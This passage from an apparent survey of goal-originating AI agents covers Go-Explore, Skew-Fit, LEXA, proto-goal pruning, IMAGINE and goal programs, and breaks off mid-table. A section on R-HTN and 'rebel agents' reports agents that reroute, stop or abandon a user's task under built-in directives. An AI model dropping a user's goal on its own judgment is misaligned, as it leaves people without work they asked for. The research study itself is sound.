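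Measurements are easier to find for robots that reorder goals they already have. *Extended Experiments*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes a robot that collects objects from tables. When the reward for a multimeter went up and a transport box was available, the robot put the multimeter in the box before handling anything else, and it collected both objects in that run. Across the physical experiments, it chose the table with the highest reward first in all 11 cases, and it recovered from all five cable entanglements and one navigation failure. It still had trouble grasping a loaded box. The robot responded well to changed circumstances, but the researchers supplied the objects and their rewards.

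### Do these agents originate goals?

We can test the methods in this section on the lamp example. Suppose the robot backs into the lever. By checking its state expectations, it detects that the hall is bright when its plan predicted darkness, and it may correctly identify the lever as the cause. But it will form a goal only if some rule connects lit lamps to goals. If it first checks whether the anomaly is a problem for its deliveries, it finds that it isn't and carries on with its parcels. This check, called problem recognition, is useful because it makes the robot ignore anomalies that don't affect its deliveries.

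The agents add conditions that nobody listed, such as "no mine at this spot". But the designers of the mine-clearing vehicle had already specified that mines in the shipping lane are bad, and the vehicle only filled in the location. This is a limited kind of goal discovery, in which the agent derives a new goal from an old purpose. Aha argues that if a designer could say in advance which goal suits each situation, the agent would only have to look up the answer and would have nothing to reason about.

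McKenney and Ruml go further and argue that a separate system for goal reasoning is unnecessary. A designer can assign costs to bad events and let a planner minimize the total. Their planner uses a method called hindsight optimization:

1. The agent imagines a number of possible worlds that are consistent with what it has observed so far.
2. For each action it could take now, it works out the cheapest way to continue in each of those worlds, as if it knew that world to be the real one.
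3. It averages the costs over the worlds and takes the action with the lowest average.

One test of this approach used a 7 by 7 grid, where a navy ship protects four cargo ships from one to three submarines that it can detect only from an adjacent square. The penalty is 1 for each move, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship and 80 for the loss of one. Suppose the agent controlling the navy ship simulates 30 possible worlds. If a submarine will hit a cargo ship next turn in one of them unless the navy ship moves closer, staying put has an average penalty of 20/30 ≈ 0.67. This is less than the penalty for moving, so the ship stays. If this happens in two worlds, the average penalty for staying rises to 1.33 and the ship moves. In this way the ship ended up patrolling, although nobody had given the agent the goal of patrolling or a rule for when to do so.

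Over 200 random worlds with three trials each, this planner had lower costs than agents that stood still, moved at random, followed a fixed patrol or went to help any nearby ship under attack. It also beat a version that never updated its beliefs about the submarines. Only a planner that could see every submarine did better. McKenney and Ruml also reject the argument that ARTUE's worse performance without goal reasoning shows that it needs goal reasoning. A petrol engine built with a carburettor stops working without its carburettor, but engines with fuel injection don't need one.

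McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE itself, and their grid is much simpler than the Navy's simulation. The experiment therefore shows that explicit goals aren't always necessary, but not that the planner would outperform ARTUE on ARTUE's own scenarios. The planner also still needs input from its designers. McKenney and Ruml wrote a table of costs instead of rules for goals, and the patrolling follows from that table and the ship's beliefs about submarines.

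Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, describe an agent that starts with no notion of its goals. It watches itself act and learns that its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to reach certain conditions. It also learns what its actions require and which conditions must come first, so it can explain each action by what it contributed. This is closer to goal inference than to originating goals, because the program was already behaving that way and the agent found a description that fits. Botelho and his co-authors say that an agent may understand itself in terms of goals that don't determine its behaviour.

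### Departing from a user's goal

Some planning agents can also refuse a goal. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) combines a user's tasks with built-in directives, such as "stay out of hazard zones". Each directive is a test that returns true if a state violates it.

The agents use hierarchical task networks, in which recipes break a task into simpler tasks until only single actions remain. For example, "reach the green square" might become "move up one square, then reach the green square". Before each action, the agent checks whether its current state violates a directive, then whether the action's predicted result would. If either does, it changes its list of tasks. In the experiments, it chose the permitted move that brought it closest to its destination, then continued planning from there.

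Muñoz-Avila and his co-authors compared three versions of an agent. The Compliant agent ignores the directives, the Nonadaptive agent stops when continuing would violate one, and the Adaptive agent looks for another way. Five simulated aircraft had to reach destinations on a 20-by-20 grid with ten hazard zones that could disappear and reappear elsewhere. Each aircraft started with 38 energy points. A normal step used 1, and a step into, out of or within a hazard zone used 20. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each version at each of 11 rates at which the zones moved.

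| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The obedient agents did worse at the user's task because they ran out of energy in the hazard zones. They incurred almost twice as many penalty points as the Adaptive agents. In a second test, a game character had to collect gold on a grid with monsters and was directed never to share a square with a monster. The Compliant character died in more than half of the episodes. The Adaptive character never died and collected the most gold, but it abandoned the user's task if a monster was on the gold.

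The design of the tests partly explains why there were no violations. Hazard zones never appeared on top of an aircraft or boxed one in, so looking one step ahead was always enough. The researchers say that an agent that couldn't retrace its steps would have to look further ahead.

Earlier rebel agents, which used goal-driven autonomy, responded to such conflicts by generating a new goal. The Adaptive agent usually keeps the user's goal and changes only the route, and when it gives up a goal, it doesn't replace it with one of its own. It also can't question its directives. If two of them apply at once, it picks one arbitrarily. The researchers consider an aircraft that can avoid a crash only by crossing a hazard zone. To cross it, the aircraft would have to weigh the directive against the reason behind it, which it can't do because the directive returns only true or false.

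## Proposing states the agent has never reached

So far, every goal the robot has found began with something that happened. Suppose there is an attic above the landing that the robot has never entered. Why would it set out to go there?

The robot can't have learned that the attic is worth reaching, because it has no experience of being there. A goal-conditioned network will output a value for "robot in attic", but that number is a guess based on other goals. Choosing goals by the pleasant surprises they promise, as Gershman suggests, runs into the same difficulty. For a given goal, the expected surprise in state s is

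U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s)

where V is the true value and V̂ is the agent's estimate. If the robot would reach the attic on its fifth step from now, the true value is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. With an estimate of 0, the expected surprise is 0.66. But suppose someone has painted a door on the living-room wall. The robot's estimate for the room behind it is also 0, and so is the true value, so there is no surprise to be had. Nothing in the robot's estimates distinguishes the attic from the painted room. Any reason to prefer the attic must come from generalization, for instance from other stairs that led somewhere.

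*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) calls it an open question, in cognitive science as well as AI, how an agent can generate goals it hasn't yet encountered. Drawing them at random doesn't work. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) points out that if goals are camera images, a random array of pixels is unlikely to be a possible view of the robot's surroundings, and the robot doesn't know beforehand which arrays are possible views. The four approaches described here all start from states the agent has already reached.

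### Returning to the edge of known territory

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) argues that earlier agents explored badly for two reasons. One is detachment, in which the agent loses track of promising places. A robot that has used up the novelty bonus on the landing gets no bonus for returning there, even if it never tried the attic stairs. The other is derailment, in which random exploratory actions stop the agent from getting back to a distant place. If 5% of actions are random and a single random action ruins a 50-step route, the agent completes the route only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of the time.

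Their algorithm, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. It groups similar states into cells. For Atari games, it shrinks the screen to a coarse grey image, and screens that look the same after shrinking share a cell.
2. It keeps an archive of the cells it has visited, with the best known route to each.
3. It picks a cell with probability proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of past explorations that passed through the cell.
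4. It returns to that cell, either by restoring a saved state of the simulator or by following a goal-conditioned policy.
5. It explores from there, for example with 100 random actions.
6. It adds any new cells to the archive.

If 99 explorations have passed through the hall and three through the landing, the hall's weight is 0.1 and the landing's is 0.5. The robot will set out from the landing five times as often as from the hall, and it will eventually climb the attic stairs by chance.

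In this form, Go-Explore never aims at an unvisited state. Its goal is the landing, and from there it acts randomly. The version with a goal-conditioned policy sometimes does aim at unvisited states. Once it has returned, it either takes random actions or gives the policy a series of new goals. When choosing these goals, it tries 10% of the time to pick a neighbouring cell that isn't in the archive. By the end of training on two games, exploring with the policy had found over four times as many cells as random actions. The agent could aim at a cell it had never visited because the designers had defined cells by room and position. With a similar floor plan, the robot could aim at the square behind the painted door, but it would fail to get there.

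Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge with cells made from shrunken screens, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm. When the researchers built the cells from features they had chosen, such as the room, the position and the keys held, and also used those features to pick cells, the average rose about 40 times, to 1.73 million. A lot therefore depends on the designer's idea of what makes a place different. Both results also relied on restoring saved states during exploration, which a robot in a real house can't do. The version with a policy doesn't need to restore states, and it averaged 97,728.

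Bagaria and colleagues use the same cycle with learned tests in place of cells.

### Giving rare images more weight

Skew-Fit generates its goals with a neural network trained on the agent's own images. Left alone, such a network mostly produces what the agent sees most often. Pong and colleagues correct this in a loop:

1. The agent draws goal images from the network, pursues them and records what it sees.
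2. It weights each recorded image by q^α, where q is the probability that the network currently gives the image and α is a number from −1 to 0.
3. It resamples the images according to their weights and retrains the network on the result.
4. It draws the next goals from the retrained network, or directly from the resampled images.

Suppose the robot has 100 images of the study door. The door is closed in 90, ajar in nine and wide open in one, and the network's probabilities match these frequencies. With α = −1, each closed-door image has a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, each ajar image 1/0.09 ≈ 11, and the single open-door image 1/0.01 = 100. Each group then has a total weight of 100.

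| | Closed | Ajar | Wide open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times reached | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Chance of being the next goal, no weighting (α = 0) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| With α = −0.5 | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| With α = −1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The robot now practises opening the door wide 33 times as often. The entropy of its goals, a measure of their diversity, rises from 0.52 bits to 1.58, the maximum for three goals.

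But the robot has no image of a state it has never visited, so reweighting can't give the attic any weight. Unvisited states can become goals only when the network blends images it has seen, or when the robot misses its goal and ends up somewhere new. Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to a uniform distribution over all valid states, but the proof assumes that the policy always has some chance of ending up in each of them, which may not be true of the attic.

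Skew-Fit worked on a real robot arm, which learned to open a door from camera images with no reward from the researchers. The arm opened the door occasionally after three hours and reached a success rate of 95% after about five and a half. Without the reweighting, it began to open the door only after five hours. Images generated in the simulated version of the task help explain the difference. The network trained without reweighting generated only images of a closed door, while Skew-Fit's network generated images of the door at various angles.

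### Planning towards disagreement

Mendonca and colleagues object that goals drawn from past images, or from a network trained on them, stay at or near the edge of what the agent has seen. Their agent, LEXA, uses a learned world model to look further ahead. It has two policies, an explorer and an achiever, and trains them as follows:

1. It trains the world model to compress images into short descriptions and to predict how its actions will change them. It also trains several small networks to make the same one-step prediction.
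2. It trains the explorer entirely on imagined sequences of actions, and rewards it for reaching states on which the small networks disagree.
3. It trains the achiever, also in imagination, to reach images picked at random from the agent's stored experience.
4. It runs both policies in the real environment for equal numbers of episodes and stores what they see.

If the networks' predictions match for the landing but differ for the top of the attic stairs, the explorer will plan a route up the stairs. The achiever starts practising "robot in attic" only after the camera has recorded the attic. The imagined attic gives the robot a direction to explore in, but never becomes a goal with its own test. The goal comes from what the robot sees when it explores, so the achiever never practises for a room that doesn't exist.

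The achiever needs a measure of how close it is to the goal image. One version of LEXA uses the cosine of the angle between the compressed descriptions of the current image and the goal image, and another predicts how many steps apart the two images are. Mendonca and colleagues tested both versions on 40 goal images that the agents had not received during training. The images showed a simulated arm rearranging a kitchen or moving blocks between bins, or a simulated quadruped or walker holding a pose.

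| Success rate, % | Kitchen | Bins | Quadruped | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, predicted steps | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| LEXA, cosine | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |
| Dynamic Distance Learning | 0.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| Skew-Fit | 0.2 | 15.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

Dynamic Distance Learning also predicts the number of steps to a goal but has no explorer. In the kitchen, the cosine version gave too much weight to the position of the arm, which is easy to match, and too little to the objects.

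The gap between LEXA and Skew-Fit isn't due only to how they find goals, because Skew-Fit ran without a world model. Two other methods scored 0 in the kitchen even with LEXA's explorer, so finding a state isn't enough if the agent can't learn to get back to it. The explorer mattered too, since LEXA didn't discover the more interesting block tasks without it.

LEXA still picks its practice goals at random. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) instead searches for goals that would be good places to explore from, as in Go-Explore.

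### Learning a new reward function

An agent can also aim beyond its experience without picking out any particular state. Meier and Mujika, in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, a paper from 2022, train a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a reward. They then train a policy on that reward, change the network so that it rewards something else, and repeat:

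1. Run the current policy and store the states it visits as negative samples.
2. Switch to random actions for a fixed number of steps, and store the states reached in this way as positive samples.
3. Retrain the reward network to output a for positive samples and −a for negative ones, including the negative samples from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the new reward, counting negative outputs as 0. The new policy starts with much of what the old one learned, and the old policy carries out the first part of each episode.

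The network minimizes the average squared error on the positive samples, plus that on the latest negative samples, plus that on all the negative samples so far. If it could fit every state separately, its output for a state would be

R = a(p − n − m)/(p + n + m)

where p, n and m are the shares of the three sets that the state makes up. Suppose a = 1 and the robot's current policy goes to the landing. If the landing makes up 20% of each set, its output is −1/3, which counts as 0. If a few random steps sometimes take the robot onto the attic stairs for the first time, the stairs appear only among the positive samples and earn a reward of 1. The next policy will go to the stairs, and random steps from there may reach the attic.

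The robot's policies had not reached the stairs before, but its random steps had. The method can go further partly because the network may also give high rewards to similar states that the robot has not yet reached.

Repeated small steps of this kind can take an agent to distant states. In a 32-by-32 maze where most wrong moves in one zone sent the agent back to the start, the algorithm reached the far corner after about 40 rounds. Random wandering would have needed about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes.

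Meier and Mujika also ran the new method on simulated bodies. For each body, they picked the best of 50 skills for its standard task and measured how long an agent trained on the task's own reward took to match that skill. This took 55 million steps on average for a humanoid, but only 340,000 for a two-legged "half-cheetah". The half-cheetah's scores varied by more than their average, so some runs probably found little of use. Seeking disagreement did slightly better than the new method on the humanoid, but found nothing useful for a four-legged "ant", where the new method did well. In Montezuma's Revenge, after learning a few hundred skills, the agent could collect a key, open a door and visit four rooms.

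Each round builds only on the one before, so the search goes deep rather than wide. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent explored only one of the first room's two exits. The agent can also get stuck where going back is difficult or impossible. It uses most of its computation to train a new policy for every reward.

### What larger world models have added

World models have improved a great deal since LEXA. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in agents based on DreamerV3, a more recent world-model system. In one test, agents explored Craftax, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools, for 5 million steps without using the game's reward, then trained on that reward for 500,000 steps. The best intrinsic reward combined novelty within the current episode with novelty over the agent's whole history,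 and the agent that used it scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same 500,000 steps of training on the game's reward, and needed about 3.1 million to match the explorer. Exploring first greatly reduced the training needed on the game's reward, but not the total number of steps.

Disagreement performed well but no longer stood out. Its gain averaged 19.8% over nine settings, compared with 23.8% for the combined novelty reward and 20.1% for random network distillation.

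The same experiments show a problem with planning in imagination. In Craftax, training a policy for longer inside a fixed world model raised its initial score up to a point, but made it worse at learning from real experience afterwards. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate familiar states well but not the transitions needed for further progress. An agent looking for new goals most needs the model to be accurate about those transitions.

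Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, make a similar criticism of disagreement, which they consider least reliable in the places an agent has explored least. Their system learns what could plausibly happen next from videos that don't record actions. It then chooses what to try in four steps:

1. A generator trained on the videos proposes several future states.
2. A second model works out which actions might lead to each one, looking only at the features that matter for the action.
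3. The world model predicts where those actions would really lead.
4. The robot tries the actions for which the proposed and predicted states differ most, and all but the generator learn from the result.

Across nine simulated tasks, this made the world model learn twice as efficiently from experience and improved the resulting policies by more than 22%. Here the robot does aim at an imagined state, though only briefly. A film of someone climbing into an attic could provide such a state for a robot that has never left the ground floor, though the attic would be new to the robot and not to the person in the film. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) combines Go-Explore with a world model in a similar way, and takes its goals from demonstrations, choosing ones that suit the agent's current ability.

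The largest world models can generate whole environments. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that practised in photorealistic worlds generated by the model Genie 3, while another model scored its attempts at tasks such as "find a lollipop in a candy store". The agent improved its scores on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and also got better at most tasks in natural settings that it hadn't trained in. This is good evidence that an agent can learn in generated environments, but weaker evidence that it can come up with its own goals for visiting them.

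### Goals that are impossible

A network that generates states will sometimes generate ones the agent can't reach. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, distinguish two kinds of infeasible target. A permanently infeasible target can't be reached from anywhere, like the room behind the painted door. A temporarily infeasible target is a real state that the agent can't reach from where it is now. For example, once the robot has broken a vase, it can't reach "vase intact on the table", though that state held earlier.

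One test environment is a grid where the agent needs a sword and a shield to defeat a monster and can't drop either after picking it up. If the agent assumes it can reach any state it can generate, it might mistakenly plan a route through a state in which it holds neither item, even when it already holds both.

Zhao and colleagues add an evaluator that estimates D(s, g), the number of steps from state s to target g. After each step to a new state s′, it applies the rule

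D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

with D = 0 once the agent has reached the target, and D = ∞ if the episode ends without reaching it. If the robot is three steps from the lamp, the estimates settle at 3, 2, 1 and 0. For the room behind the painted door, there is no 0 to settle on. If every estimate starts at 5, the rule raises them to 6, then to 7, and so on. In practice, the evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps up to some maximum, and the agent rejects a target that it is unlikely to reach in the time available.

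Learning by hindsight uses only targets that the agent has reached, so an evaluator trained this way is never trained on impossible ones and may well approve them. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train it on targets from the generator and states from other episodes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that covers this work, reports that the evaluator significantly reduced such mistakes in several types of planning agent and improved their performance.

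But an agent that rejects too many proposed goals will never try anything difficult. The attic and the painted room may look equally far away to a robot that has never climbed the attic stairs.

### Goals that are unfamiliar but worthless

A state can be possible and new but not worth reaching. In Montezuma's Revenge, Meier and Mujika's agent first learned to lose all its lives. It often lost a life through random actions, and its earlier policies hadn't produced a screen with fewer lives. After that, it explored with no lives left, so any mistake ended the episode. The researchers solved this by cutting the life counter out of the image so that the agent would ignore this kind of novelty.

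Skew-Fit would probably have similar trouble with a television tuned to static, since each frame is extremely rare. None of the four methods can assess whether a new state is useful, so the agent has to judge that when it chooses among goals.

Looking for something new can also get in the way of a goal the agent already has. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to drive to a fridge. When most of the fridge was hidden at the start, the robot succeeded in five out of six episodes with a bonus for uncertainty and one out of six without it. When the fridge was in full view, it succeeded in 19 out of 22 episodes with the bonus and 21 without it. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. The paper calls this "goal discovery", although the robot had been told to go to the fridge and only had to find out where it was.

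### How new is a generated state?

Suppose the robot has seen the study door closed and wide open. A generator trained on those images may propose a half-open door. This goal is new in that no stored image matches it, but it lies between two states the robot already knows. The robot could probably reach it by starting to open the door and stopping early.

*AnyGoal* (2026) tests whether world models can predict what happens when familiar states and actions occur in new combinations. A diverse set of models had difficulty with even this modest novelty. A robot that has often carried parcels and often climbed stairs may therefore be wrong about what happens when it carries a parcel upstairs, which would make its plans for doing so wrong too.

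The robot could take the study door off its hinges and use it as a ramp for the parcels. This goal involves only the door, the stairs and the parcels, all of which the robot has seen many times, but it doesn't lie between any two of the robot's images. A generator that learns to produce images like the ones it has seen is therefore unlikely to propose it.

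## Composing new goals from features, words and programs

The robot could aim for the ramp if it built its goals out of parts instead of storing them as images. Suppose it has a test for whether one object is lying on another, which it has used for parcels on tables and rugs on floors. If it fills in the study door and the stairs, it gets the goal "study door lying on stairs", which it can already test for although it has never seen the door off its hinges. Such a representation is compositional, meaning that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and how they fit together.

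The number of possible goals grows exponentially with the number of features. Take ten yes-or-no features, such as "lamp lit", "study door open" and "key in gripper". A goal can require each feature to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, including the empty one that ignores everything. Any one state of the house satisfies 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, because a satisfied goal either requires each feature's current value or ignores that feature. So after 20 different states, the robot has seen at most 20,480 combinations satisfied, which leaves at least 38,569 it has never seen satisfied.

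That is far more than the robot can use. At one minute per combination, it would need 41 days to try them all. With 20 features, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations, which would take more than 6,600 years. Many combinations would also be impossible, such as having the key in the gripper and in the drawer at once.

### Pruning combinations of features

In *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a designer supplies a large, rough set of candidate goals, called proto-goals, and the agent finds the useful ones. Each proto-goal is a yes-or-no test on a single step from one state to the next. The designer has to know roughly what matters in the environment, but not how to solve the task. For example, a game with text messages could have one proto-goal for every word that might appear. To turn a proto-goal into a goal, the agent adds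 a discount factor and a reward of 1 for passing the test.

The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It drops every proto-goal that it has never observed.
2. It drops those it can't reach. For each proto-goal g, it estimates V_seek(s, g), the value of trying to bring g about from state s. It keeps g only if this value is above 0.5 in at least one state.
3. It drops those it can't control. It estimates a second value, V_avoid(s, g), for a policy that loses 1 whenever g comes about and so tries to prevent it. It keeps g only if the average of V_seek exceeds the average of −V_avoid by at least 0.1.
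4. It scores the rest by desirability, u(g) = R(g) + 1/√N(g). Here R(g) is the average external reward on the steps where g came about, and N(g) is the number of times it has come about. The agent draws 100 goals with probabilities proportional to their scores.
5. It picks a goal to pursue. It sorts the goals into five groups by how long they usually take, chooses a group at random, draws five goals from it by novelty, and pursues the one it is most likely to reach. A tenth of the time, it pursues the external reward instead.
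6. It combines goals that it has mastered. If it succeeds in more than 60% of its recent attempts at each of two goals, it adds a new proto-goal that requires both at once.

The first three steps test whether a goal is plausible. Suppose a robot trying to light the lamp gets an average value of 0.7. When it tries to keep the lamp dark, it still lights it by accident often enough to make −V_avoid 0.05. The difference is 0.65, so the robot keeps "lamp lit" as a goal. For "cat on the stairs", both numbers might be 0.4, because the cat goes there whatever the robot does. The difference is 0, so the robot drops the goal.

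In the larger experiments, the agent never acts on these estimates, so they can be crude. It computes them about ten times a minute, using a simple linear method on samples of 1,024 steps.

The remaining goals then differ in desirability. If the robot has lit the lamp 25 times without reward, the lamp scores 0.2. A dumbwaiter that it has raised once, also without reward, scores 1. "Parcel in study", which it has achieved four times for a reward of 1, scores 1.5. The robot would draw these three goals 7%, 37% and 56% of the time.

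An agent can limit the number of new goals by combining only goals it has already mastered. In an example from Bagaria and colleagues, an agent that can get a key and can reach a door adds the goal of being at the door with the key. Their agent never requires a feature to be false, so ten features give at most 1,024 combinations instead of 59,049.

They first tested the method on a small version of the taxi task, a 5-by-5 grid with 34 proto-goals: 25 for the taxi's position, five for the passenger's and four for the destination. The agent's goals at first involved the taxi's position and later also the passenger's. It always excluded the destination, which it couldn't change. Over 20 runs, it solved the task reliably and with less experience than a standard agent that explored by taking occasional random actions.

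In MiniHack, a set of puzzles based on the game NetHack, the agent had to push boulders into a river to make a bridge. Its proto-goals were the words in the game's messages. "Water" appeared both when a boulder fell in and when the player fell in and sank, but the combination "boulder and water" identified the event that helped. The agent did better than R2D2 in all six versions of the puzzle, though R2D2 is a weak comparison because it has no special method for exploring.

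Agent57 is a stronger agent that adds a novelty reward to R2D2. The researchers compared it with the agent with proto-goals on a level of Baba Is You, a game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. To win, the player had to push a word into place to create a winning condition and then touch the right block. The agent with proto-goals learned to do this within 200 million frames. Agent57 did not, although it could solve the level when trained for up to a billion frames. Agent57 also had no list of proto-goals from a designer.

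It isn't clear whether this agent can aim for a combination that has never occurred. The first step seems to rule this out, but the published pseudocode adds each new combination directly to the list of observed proto-goals, and the agent provisionally accepts a proto-goal if a sample of its experience contains no example of it. Taken literally, this would also let through impossible combinations, such as being in two places at once, which no sample can contain. Yet the researchers report that the agent is overwhelmed by such goals only when pruning is removed. The first step is therefore probably filtering out many combinations that have never occurred, in which case two features must occur together by chance before the agent can aim for both. The robot would discover "at the study door with the key" in this way, but not the ramp.

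### Recombining sentences

An agent that states its goals in words can aim for things it has no record of. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent called IMAGINE that makes up new goals from descriptions of its own behaviour. It lives in a two-dimensional simulated world with 32 types of object, three of which appear at a time. It can move, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow. Animals grow when given food or water, but plants grow only when given water.

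A second program plays the part of a caregiver. At the end of each episode it describes what the agent has achieved, for example "you grasp red door". The agent starts with no goals and learns as follows:

1. It turns each description into a goal by removing "you".
2. It learns a test of success. The final state is a positive example for every sentence the caregiver used and a negative example for every other sentence the agent knows. From these examples, a neural network learns to judge whether a scene matches a sentence.
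3. It looks for pairs of sentences that differ in one word and treats the two words as interchangeable. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it concludes that "grasp" and "grow" can replace each other.
4. It makes these substitutions in other sentences. "Grasp green tree" becomes "grow green tree", which nobody has said to it.
5. It practises known and imagined goals equally often, and rewards itself according to the learned test.

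An imagined sentence can serve as a goal only because the learned test also works for sentences that the caregiver has never used.

This world had 256 achievable goals. The caregiver never mentioned 64 of them, including every goal about growing plants. Substitution produced 136 new sentences, 56 of which described unmentioned goals. The other 80 were ungrammatical, such as "grasp red blue thing", or impossible, such as "grow red lamp". On the 64 unmentioned goals, agents that had imagined goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that had not.

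Some of the improvement came from practising imagined goals, such as growing plants. Before the agent began to imagine goals, it treated plants like animals and brought them food or water equally often. Once it practised growing plants, its own test rewarded it only for bringing water, and it gradually brought water more often. Colas and colleagues had not told it that plants could grow or that they needed water.

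Several comparisons help to explain the result:

- Random strings of familiar words did not improve success on the held-out goals, so practising with any unfamiliar sentence isn't enough.
- Agents that imagined only half as many goals still improved. They did about as well on similar goals that they hadn't imagined as on those they had.
- When the researchers replaced the useless sentences with random ones and doubled their number, the improvement was no longer significant.
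- Imagination made no difference to agents whose policy processed the whole scene at once. They succeeded about 15% of the time with it and 17% without. The successful agents applied the same network to each object separately, which made it easier to transfer what they had learned about a lion to a tree.

The agent also tried to grow furniture by bringing it food or water, which the researchers compare to a child feeding a doll. An agent that has seen animals grow this way has no reason to assume that furniture won't until it tries.

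The agent in IMAGINE had more help than the robot would get in a house. When the agent chose a goal, the caregiver arranged the scene to make success possible, for example by including a green tree and some water for "grow green tree". The agent depended less on the caregiver's descriptions. Agents that imagined goals and had the caregiver present in only 10% of episodes did as well on the held-out goals as agents that didn't imagine goals but always had the caregiver.

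Substitution could also produce the ramp. If the robot knew "put rug on floor", "put rug on stairs" and "put door on floor", it could replace "floor" with "stairs" in the last one and get "put door on stairs". But it couldn't use a word it had never heard. The caregiver never said "flower", so IMAGINE could not generate any of the eight held-out goals about flowers.

### Goals as programs

Goals that involve order, counting or degrees of success are hard to express as short sentences or lists of features. For example, a child might decide to throw a ball so that it bounces off the wall into a bin, with extra points for throwing from the far side of the room. To judge how well a throw meets this goal, an agent has to track the sequence of events and calculate a score.

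Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, represent such goals as programs that take a record of behaviour and return a score. They first collected goals from people. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and then made up a single-player game. The game could use only what was in the room and had to include a way of keeping score. Participants described the setup, play and scoring in their own words, and could try the game and revise it. Successful participants took 44 minutes on average. After removing duplicates and games that were unclear or broke the rules, the researchers had 98 games and 382 recordings of people exploring and playing in the room.

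The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language. It is based on the language that planners use for goals and actions, with additions for ideas that the original couldn't express. Every program has at least one preference, which describes something to look out for during play, and a scoring rule. It may also have a setup and a condition for ending the game. A game in which the player puts a bin on the bed and throws balls into it might look like this, in simplified form:

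```
setup:       on(bed, bin) throughout the game

preference:  for any ball b, in this order:
               once   agent_holds(b)
               hold   not agent_holds(b) and in_motion(b)
               once   not in_motion(b) and in(bin, b)

scoring:     1 point each time the preference is met
```

"Once" means the condition must be true at some moment, and "hold" means it must stay true over a stretch of moments. An interpreter checks the record of play against the three lines in turn. If the player picks up a ball, throws it and it comes to rest in the bin, the score rises by 1. If the ball bounces out onto the rug, the third line fails and the score doesn't change. In this simplified version, a player could also score by holding a ball over the bin and dropping it, because a falling ball moves without being held. To exclude that, the programmer could add a condition about where the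 player stands, as some participants did in their games.

Writing the games as programs lets researchers count how often people reuse ideas. Ignoring which objects were involved, Davidson and colleagues found 126 different structures. The five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, with the line for an object moving freely appearing most often, but 63 appeared only once. People also relied on physical common sense. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

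### Generating games that people might have made

The next step was to generate new programs. A random program in this language is usually nonsense, so the researchers first needed a measure of how human-like a program is. Their fitness function is a weighted sum,

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) is a list of 89 features of game g, each between 0 and 1, and θ contains their weights. Some features measure the size of the program, whether it has redundant parts and whether its sections refer to the same objects. Two of them estimate whether the game is physically possible, by checking whether anyone in the 382 recordings ever made its conditions true.

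To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each real game. Each time, they deleted a random branch of the program and grew a new one at random. They then chose weights that gave the real game a higher score than its damaged copies, by minimizing

loss = −ln[e^f(real) / (e^f(real) + Σ e^f(damaged))]

If a real game scores 3 and two damaged copies score 1 and 0, the loss is about 0.17. If the first copy scores 3 instead of 1, the loss rises to 0.72. So training concentrates on the damaged games that are hardest to tell from real ones.

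A search for nothing but high fitness would tend to produce many versions of one typical game. The researchers therefore used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best example of each of many kinds:

1. It divides the possible games into 2,000 cells according to how many preferences they have, which of nine common types these belong to, and whether there is a setup.
2. It fills some cells with random programs. None of the human games go in.
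3. It picks a stored game and changes it, for example by regrowing a branch or by swapping parts with another game.
4. It works out the new game's cell and fitness. It keeps the game if the cell is empty or if the new game is fitter than the one already there.
5. It repeats the last two steps.

By the end of the search, 1,889 of the 2,000 generated games were fitter than the least fit human game, and half were fitter than the median human game. This shows that the search worked, but the fitness function may not match people's judgments of what is human-like.

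To find out, Davidson and colleagues asked 100 other people to rate games without telling them where the games came from. The human games occupied only 47 of the 2,000 cells. The researchers took 30 human games from different cells, the 30 "matched" games that the model had generated for the same cells, and 30 "unmatched" games from cells with no human example. A language model, GPT-4, helped turn all the programs into plain English, so that human games would not stand out by their wording. Each person rated three games of each kind on seven five-point scales. The table gives the estimated differences for five of them, with an asterisk where a difference is statistically significant:

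| Rating | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched | Matched minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40* | 1.20* |
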